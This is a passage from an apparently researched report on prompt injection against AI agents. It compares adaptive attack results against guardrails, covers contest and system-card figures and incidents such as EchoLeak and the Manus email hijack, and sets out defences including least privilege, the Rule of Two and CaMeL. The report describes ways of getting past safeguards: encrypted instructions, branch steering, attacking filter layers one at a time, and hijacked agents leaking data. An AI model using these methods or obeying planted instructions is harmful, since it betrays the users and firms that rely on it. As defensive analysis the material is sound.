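These tests paired the four detectors with Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON with Llama 3.3 70B. Against MELON, an adaptive attacker who only learned from results succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one who also knew how MELON compares its two runs succeeded in 95%.

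The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. It also beat two jailbreak defences, succeeding 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized warning to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method. DataSentinel had to stop an injection from switching the model between judging the mood of a text and spotting spam. The attack switched the task every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

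### The model behind the guardrail

The 1% in the first row comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, which already resisted most static attacks by itself. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

Static attacks had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini even without a guardrail. A vendor could therefore add a useless guardrail to GPT-5 Mini, run the same attacks and truthfully report that none succeeded. The search program succeeded against the unguarded model in 75% of scenarios.

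The next table gives the search results for these two models. The median number of tries covers only the scenarios where the attack succeeded.

| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median tries | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: attack success | GPT-5 Mini: median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% | 73.5 |
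| Repeating the user's request | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI's detector | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% | 82 |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% | 110 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard brought the attack success rate below 89%, and it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Several guardrails forced the attacker to make two or three times as many attempts, which is a modest gain against an automated attacker.

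The results for GPT-5 Mini are more mixed. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting methods add no robustness, but attacks on this model succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. PIGuard and Model Armor also did better than no guardrail. Some of these differences may be luck, because the attack search varies a lot from run to run and Nasr and colleagues ran it once per scenario. They believe that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

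### Were the attackers unrealistically strong?

Nasr and colleagues put no limit in principle on the attacker's computing power, but the search program used little. Every median in the table is 110 tries or fewer, and one person could send that many emails in a day.

Feedback was probably a bigger advantage. After every try, the program received the agent's output and, when it attacked a detector, the detector's verdict and confidence score. Someone emailing the company assistant would see much less, unless they had practised on their own copy of it. The contest participants had less information than the program, since the organizers hid the models' names and didn't tell them whether a defence was present. They still produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against repeated requests and 69 against MELON.

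Guardrails might also work better in combination, and Nasr and colleagues mostly tested them individually. They also ran each guardrail with MetaSecAlign, and the search program succeeded against these pairs from 64% of the time (with PIGuard) to 99% (with either prompting method). They say their attacks also got past several guardrails at once, but they give no separate rates for this. A firm that combines a trained model, a detector and a check on tool calls can't work out its own risk from these figures.

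The rates are also not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could. Making a model print a certain word, as in the StruQ test, is a different task from making an agent send an email to a stranger.

For each guardrail, the contest also allowed one comparison between a task with the guardrail and the same task without it. With MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Spotlighting, the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. Participants chose what to attack and how often, so a few persistent people could have changed either result.

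The experiments are strong evidence that a low attack success rate on static tests is a poor guide to how a guardrail will perform against adaptive attackers, but much weaker evidence that guardrails are useless. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful as a limited part of a broader defence because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

### People and programs

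Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios. People broke all of them and the program broke 69%. This comparison favours people, because a scenario counted as broken if anyone in the contest broke it, while the program had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

Programs have improved since then. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red against defending models that learned at the same time. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public contest. Human attackers had succeeded in only a small share of those scenarios.

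OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red met all three of its goals on the live machine. It cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The contest that OpenAI copied was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent that was checking email to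 mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look far lower than those of Nasr and colleagues partly because they are per attempt rather than per scenario. At least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

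The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The increase didn't slow down, even for the most resistant models. It would have slowed if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses.

Attacks that broke a resistant model often worked on weaker ones. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A firm therefore gains little protection by keeping its assistant's model secret, because an attacker can develop an attack on a different model.

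The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing an injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't study attackers who continue after the agent's first response. Dziemian's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

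### What the system cards measure

The rates for Claude Opus 5 mentioned earlier, 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark that grew out of this contest. According to Anthropic's July card, the benchmark is a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. Nobody rewrote them in response to Opus 5, so the 2.0% is the rate for an attacker who tries up to 15 proven attacks. That is a harder test than most static sets, but it is not adaptive.

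The card also gives results from adaptive attackers. In the coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack when the models used extended thinking.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
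| Computer use | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The improvement over Opus 4.8 is large. But in the coding test, although only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, attackers succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. The rate per attempt alone therefore makes Opus 5 look much safer than the rate per scenario does.

An attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself might also do better than Shade did in the coding test, because Anthropic trained Shade on the same scenarios but against older models. But Anthropic notes that real attackers risk detection with every attempt and usually don't know the system they are attacking. When it published the card, Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

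Small differences in such tables mean little. For Claude Mythos 5, the number of broken coding scenarios rose from 8 to 11 when Anthropic switched the safeguards on.

The browser result of zero in the last row depends on a detector that reads incoming text and a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. For a firm that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without these safeguards, the relevant figure is 11 of 129. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

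OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate on direct injections using attacks from GPT-Red, which it has also used to train its models since GPT-5.3. The rate therefore shows that the training worked against GPT-Red. Single attempts from the Gray Swan set succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the Gray Swan set contains indirect injections and the figure comes from a competitor, but a buyer should give more weight to results from attacks the developer didn't train on.

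Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. But Gray Swan also supplies Anthropic's attack tool and develops tests with Nvidia, so it isn't completely independent. Still, the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is so wide that a firm's choice of model probably matters more than its choice of add-on guardrail.

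### When more training attacks don't help

Developers often use an automated tool to find successful attacks, then train the model to resist them. He and colleagues found in November 2026 that a tool that finds more attacks may not produce better training data.

An experiment by He and colleagues compared two attack tools that use reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. *PISmith* (2026), by the tool's developers, reports a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano on a test where every static attack failed. In He and colleagues' experiment, PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks on the small model Qwen3-4B and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

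He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and a small Llama model on each collection in two ways, by having them imitate correct behaviour and by rewarding them for it. They tested each agent on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack it hadn't seen in training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful kind of attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
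|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The agents trained on PISmith's attacks did worse in three of four settings, but two of those differences amount to one or two tasks. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that training on more attacks makes an agent stronger, though it doesn't establish that it makes the agent weaker. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than a random sample would give.

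He et al. think the attack tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can earn its reward by reusing that trick across tasks. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so rephrasing the same trick can satisfy them. To test this explanation, they sorted the successful attacks by strategy and measured how well those strategies accounted for a separate set of injections. This score stopped improving early in training for both tools.

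Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new strategy. Static attacks almost never worked on agents trained this way. Attacks that kept changing over about 250 tries hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (65% versus 62%). These results are promising, but even 0 hijacks in 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate before Nasr and colleagues reached 96%, so PIPETTE also needs to be tested by outsiders with stronger attackers.

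### Failures in deployed products

Researchers have also bypassed guardrails in products that people use. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot closely resembles the company assistant. It read emails from outsiders and could also access a customer's internal data. A single email could get past Copilot's injection filter and make Copilot send some of that data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

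TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs sent disguised instructions to a Gmail account connected to the AI agent Manus. The agent decoded the text and ran it as program code on its server. Manus warned the account's owner about the email only after the code had run, so an auditor who checked only whether Manus detected the email would have recorded a success. The researchers' code was harmless, and the attack no longer works.

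*Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) reports on a technique that hides malicious instructions by encrypting them. According to the researchers who developed it, the instructions become readable only inside a trusted execution environment, after the guardrail has checked the encrypted version. A guardrail that reads only encrypted text cannot recognize the instructions. Ball and colleagues' proofs about filters rely on a similar gap between what a filter can read and what becomes readable later.

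These cases show that attacks on real products are possible. They don't show how often criminals attempt them or succeed.

### What a convincing test includes

A firm should test its assistant as a complete system, then repeat the test with the guardrail switched off. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the guardrail or the model stopped the attacks. The firm should also record the exact settings, because they can change the results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but 43.5% of the time with its reasoning mode on.

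The attackers should know how the guardrail works, see what the agent does and have a fixed number of tries. The results should give success rates after one, ten and a hundred tries, both per attempt and per scenario. Results from single attempts can mislead a buyer comparing models. In the Cisco study, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% over several turns, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that the two tests ranked the models differently. Most of these attacks seem to come from the user, so the rates don't apply to hostile email, though single-attempt results can mislead there too.

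Tests should include at least some attackers that are new to the developer, because a model trained against one attack tool can learn to resist that particular tool. Nasr and colleagues recommend using people as well as programs to attack the system, and giving those people the details of every defence in it. They also ask researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves and to publish code that lets others try.

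The test needs a reliable way to decide whether an attack succeeded, such as the ordinary code that AgentDojo uses. Using a model to score attacks is riskier. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which gave no information about the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

The same report should state how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes with the guardrail on and at what threshold.

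This kind of test can show that a guardrail is broken but can't prove that it is secure. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of scenarios are vulnerable, the firm would need to test about 300 randomly chosen scenarios without a successful attack. Even then, the claim would hold only for attackers no more skilled or persistent than those in the test.

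## What remains protected when a filter or guardrail fails?

If the company assistant can't send email outside the firm, a planted instruction can't make it email a contract to a stranger, even if the instruction gets past every filter. Limits like this are more reliable than extra filters because they don't depend on recognizing an attack. They also make the assistant less useful, so it helps to know first how much protection a firm can gain from additional filters.

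### Adding layers

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, the second and third filters add nothing, and 10% of attacks still get through. In general, the share that gets through is

P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂),

where Mᵢ means that filter i misses the attack. If the second filter misses half of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses 80% of the remainder, 4% of attacks get through. That is 40 times the figure for independent filters.

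Filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss similar attacks. An adaptive attacker also looks for the misses they share, so even a combination that does well on a static test set may do badly later. Nasr and colleagues, for example, got past several guardrails at once. Combining filters also increases false alarms, since three filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs can together flag almost 3%.

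*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that a set of layered safeguards stopped every conventional attack, but that an attack aimed at each layer in turn succeeded 71% of the time on the same questions. The researchers still recommend layers, but with changes to how developers build them.

The main change is to hide which layer blocked a request, because an attacker who knows this can work on one layer at a time. *STACK* (McKenzie et al., 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports that the interface to Claude Opus 4 revealed the layer directly and that outsiders could infer it for GPT-5. A developer can have the main model write every refusal so that they look alike. The developer can also run each request through all the layers even after one has flagged it, which uses more computing power but prevents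 a quick refusal from revealing that the first filter blocked the request.

McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers to keep their filters distinct from any model the public can use. Otherwise, an attacker can develop an attack on the public model and then try it on the real system. It helps to train the filter on private data and to avoid offering it as a separate moderation service.

Good safeguards can make attacks much more expensive. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300 per model, and only $24 in Grok's weakest area. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The $14,000 figure reflects only the attacks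 FAR.AI ran, so a better method might be cheaper.

### Flagging accounts and repairing filters

A provider can also review, slow down or close an account that sets off unusually many alarms. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's filters needed 660,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 a day, the same attack would take one account almost two years, and an attacker who wanted to finish within a week would need about 95 accounts. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get and stop a banned user from signing up again.

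These measures mostly slow down attackers who need many attempts on the provider's system. They do much less against an expert who needs only a few attempts, or against someone who has already developed the attack on a downloadable model.

Another measure is to repair the filter quickly once someone finds a way past it. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested an early version of this, generating many variants of a newly observed jailbreak and fine-tuning the filter on them. With only a few examples of each jailbreak, this substantially reduced the success rate of similar attacks and of some different ones, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. But the developer first has to hear about the jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, but researchers lack a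 safe and reliable way to report one.

Account measures do little against indirect prompt injection because the attacker never needs an account. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can only write text somewhere the agent will read it, such as an email or a hotel review. The account that triggers the alarm belongs to the employee who asked the agent for a summary, so closing it would punish the victim. The firm can block the sender's address, but a new one costs almost nothing.

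The attacker doesn't need to see the assistant's answers either. Ma and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction to redirect payments can count the payments that arrive. A provider might notice attackers who practise on their own subscriptions, but not those who practise elsewhere. Rapid repair can still help after someone discovers a malicious email, but discovery may take a while because a successful injection can leave no sign in the answer the employee reads.

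### Least privilege

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that each program should have only the access its task requires. To summarize a supplier's emails, the assistant needs to read them but not to open the contracts folder, delete messages or send anything. The code around the model can grant access for one request at a time. A planted instruction may cause the model to attempt something outside that access, but the code will block it.

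Ma and colleagues tested a system of this kind, Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only information about which versions had worked. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, the injections succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 28.0% with the detector PIGuard and 7.7% with Progent. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points, whereas PIGuard cut it by a quarter to a half. Some attacks still succeeded against Progent because an attacker can sometimes misuse access that the task requires.

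A sandbox applies the same rule to the computer the agent runs on. The security vendor Sophos describes how OpenClaw, a popular agent, can run its tool calls in separate containers that limit which files and programs they can reach. Users have to turn this on, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that the boundary is imperfect. A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted tool. If the company assistant is allowed to send email from inside its sandbox, it can still email the contract.

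### Human approval

The firm can let the assistant draft an email but require the employee to approve it before the code sends it. This would probably stop the contract theft if the employee checked the recipient and the attachment. The code should show both exactly as it will send them, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description.

People who approve many actions stop reading them carefully. An employee who approves 40 actions every working day approves about 10,000 a year, of which perhaps one is malicious. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had recently fallen for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. The firm should ask for approval only for risky actions, such as sending a file to an address the assistant has never used.

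### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple way to decide when an agent needs such limits. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrusted input.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises that an agent working on its own should have at most two of these properties in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on a similar one for the Chromium browser and partly on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

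The company assistant has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails, can open the firm's files and can send messages. So did Microsoft 365 Copilot when a single email could make it leak a customer's data. The firm could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | How the firm could do it | What happens to the contract theft | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | Let the assistant read only emails from approved senders | The stranger's email never reaches the model | The assistant can't handle new contacts, and an attacker may take over an approved sender's account |
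| B, sensitive access | Give the assistant no access to the firm's files or mailbox | There is no contract to steal | The assistant can't do most of its job |
| C, outward action | Send only to approved recipients, or after an employee has checked the draft | The assistant can't send the contract to the attacker by itself | Employees have to check drafts, and may do so carelessly |

The last option suits this firm best, because the assistant is mainly for reading emails and files. But the firm has to find every way the assistant can communicate. In a similar example, Meta recommends that a travel assistant not visit web addresses it has put together itself, because it could put private data into an address and send it to whoever runs the website.

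An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the firm's files. The switch must last for the rest of the session, because a malicious instruction from the web may still be in the model's context.

Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege because it addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. For example, an assistant that can't send anything could still give the employee a false summary, and an agent without private data could still send spam.

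### How CaMeL works

A firm that wants its assistant to send routine emails would lose that function if it removed outward actions altogether. Several designs try to allow such actions safely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper discussed by Willison (2025), describes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks to improve security.

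The most studied design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends Willison's 2023 proposal, in which one language model plans and has access to tools but never receives untrusted text, and a second model without tools processes that text.

Suppose an employee writes, "Send Hartley the document they asked for in their last email, at the address they gave." CaMeL handles this in four steps:

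1. The planning model reads only the employee's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. When the plan needs information from the email, the interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
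3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks the tool, the values it will receive and their labels. The policy is also ordinary code, and it allows or blocks the call. The system can also ask the employee to decide.

The plan might look like this:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Hartley")
title = ask_reader("Which document does this email request?", email)
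address = ask_reader("Which address should it go to?", email)
document = find_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

If the email also contains an instruction to forward every contract to a stranger, the planning model never receives it. The reading model may receive it and even try to follow it, but it has no tools, and the plan stays the same. If the employee had asked only for a summary, the plan would contain no line that sends anything, and no wording in the email could add one. Similarly, the values passed to a parameterised query cannot change its template.

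The plan alone doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can still change the values in it. The email could persuade the reading model to return the attacker's address, and the plan would send the document there. This was a flaw in Willison's original idea, and the labels are meant to fix it. In simplified form, a value v computed from a and b gets the labels

sources(v) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

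readers(v) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b).

A value computed from two others inherits all their sources, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read the result. The interpreter can therefore trace the address to an email. The firm's policy could allow a recipient only if the employee typed the address or it appears in the supplier register. The policy could also require the recipient to be on the document's list of permitted readers, which would stop Hartley from getting another supplier's contract by asking for it.

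The design also improves privacy. According to Willison, the reading model can be a small one that runs on the firm's own computers because its task is easier. The company that provides the planning model would then never see the emails.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but estimates of how much it reduces task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes the original results as nearly complete protection with comparable task performance. In later tests, task performance fell much more.

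Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall. On four of the five models, it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Their attacks were adaptive but ran for only six rounds, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed roughly 800 tries.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's published code against all 629 AgentDojo test cases. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. CaMeL's score is probably too low, because a rival's adaptation may not show it at its best.

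Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent assigning work to the others, and ran 949 attacks on each model. Each agent used CaMeL separately. They didn't configure any policies, so the protection came only from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
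|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

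On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest models. Better models seem to write better plans. Still, a loss of 13 points means that about one in eight of all the tasks the assistant receives would go back to the employee, even though the assistant could have completed them without CaMeL.

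Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from having to plan in advance. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for output it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of every tool's output format. A firm would need to do the same for its email connector and every other tool the assistant uses.

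### What CaMeL leaves open

Someone has to write and update the policies. If the firm's supplier register contains a fraudster's address, a policy that trusts the register will allow the email. If the policy is too strict, employees will have to approve many harmless actions and may stop checking them. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly for these reasons.

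CaMeL also can't guarantee that the content of a permitted action is true. A planted instruction could make the reading model return a false summary, and the interpreter would deliver it to the employee, as its plan specifies.

Vague requests are another difficulty. An employee might ask the assistant to do everything on a to-do list stored on a web page. The planning model can't plan those actions without knowing what they are, and letting the page's text determine them would allow an attacker who can change that text to determine them too. Ma and colleagues found that such requests were also the most dangerous without a defence. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and no more than 63.9% of the time when the user named the action.

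An attacker may also influence which part of a plan runs. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the contract if Hartley's email accepts the price, and otherwise to request a new quote. A forged email could make the assistant send the contract without adding anything to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent needs a plan with many branches for what might appear, and a fake button can make it follow a dangerous one.

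A defence called COBRA checks a computer-use agent's web requests and tool calls. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists several problems that COBRA doesn't solve. For example, it can't reliably determine the meaning of free text inside a valid request, and it doesn't cover programs that communicate in other ways. It is also unclear how an agent with a fixed plan should recover from an unexpected screen without showing that screen to the planning model.

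CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, which makes some rules awkward to express. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. The agent breaks this rule by leaving a ticket unhandled, so no single call violates it. Their system checks the whole plan before it runs. If a path through the plan breaks a rule, the system sends that path back to the planning model to fix. This can also avoid running a long plan that the policy would block at the last step. However, the method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

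### When agents give each other instructions

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test all exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent put the summary into a request to the agent that sends messages. That third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to email an outside address.

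Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such group of two or more agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely use results in their requests to each other. Someone can always ask for a task in which one agent's result becomes part of another's instructions.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The coordinating agent can write "send the attached summary to the recipient", but it has to pass the summary as data that the next planning model can't see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version in the AgentDojo test. On AssetOpsBench, it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL on average, and less than one point fewer with the two strongest models.

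### Use in products

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced the release of a similar design, FIDES, in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES, which comes from the research paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels carry over from one tool call to the next, and a policy checks them before a sensitive tool runs.

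Microsoft has also built prototypes for the command-line version of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. In one example attack, a stranger posts a request on a public software project, asking the assistant to copy information from a private project into a public comment. With labels, the code can detect that private information is about to become public and block the comment, even if the model follows the stranger's request.

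Developers can build with FIDES, but Microsoft still described it as experimental in June, and its release doesn't show that many firms rely on it in live systems. It is unclear whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic use CaMeL or anything similar in their own assistants. A firm that wants protection now can start with least privilege, approved recipients and human checks on unusual emails, none of which require a new kind of agent.

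## Why do organisations rely on these controls, and what do laws require?

Any firm can already limit what its AI assistant can access and who it can send information to, but official surveys suggest that many firms have no security measures for AI. Firms with such measures must satisfy customers, insurers and regulators, who mostly ask for evidence they can inspect.

### How many organisations use them?

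There seems to be no reliable figure for how many organisations use model cards, AI-BOMs, content filters or prompt injection guardrails. The Hugging Face studies described earlier count models, not the firms that use them. Official surveys ask more broadly whether a firm does anything about AI security.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it in late 2025. Of these businesses, 24% said they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

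DSIT does not break down the 24% by type of control, so it could include both a firm with a one-page policy and one that tests its assistant every month. About a third of the group had not yet adopted any AI, so some of the firms without security practices had no AI tools to protect.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure. In its survey, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% did so only once.

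The two surveys probably reached very different organisations. The Forum classes employers with up to 1,000 staff as small, whereas more than half of the businesses in DSIT's sample were micro businesses, which usually have fewer than ten employees. The survey questions also differ. An assessment before deployment could mean a week of attacks by hired experts or an hour spent reading the model card.

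### What customers and auditors can check

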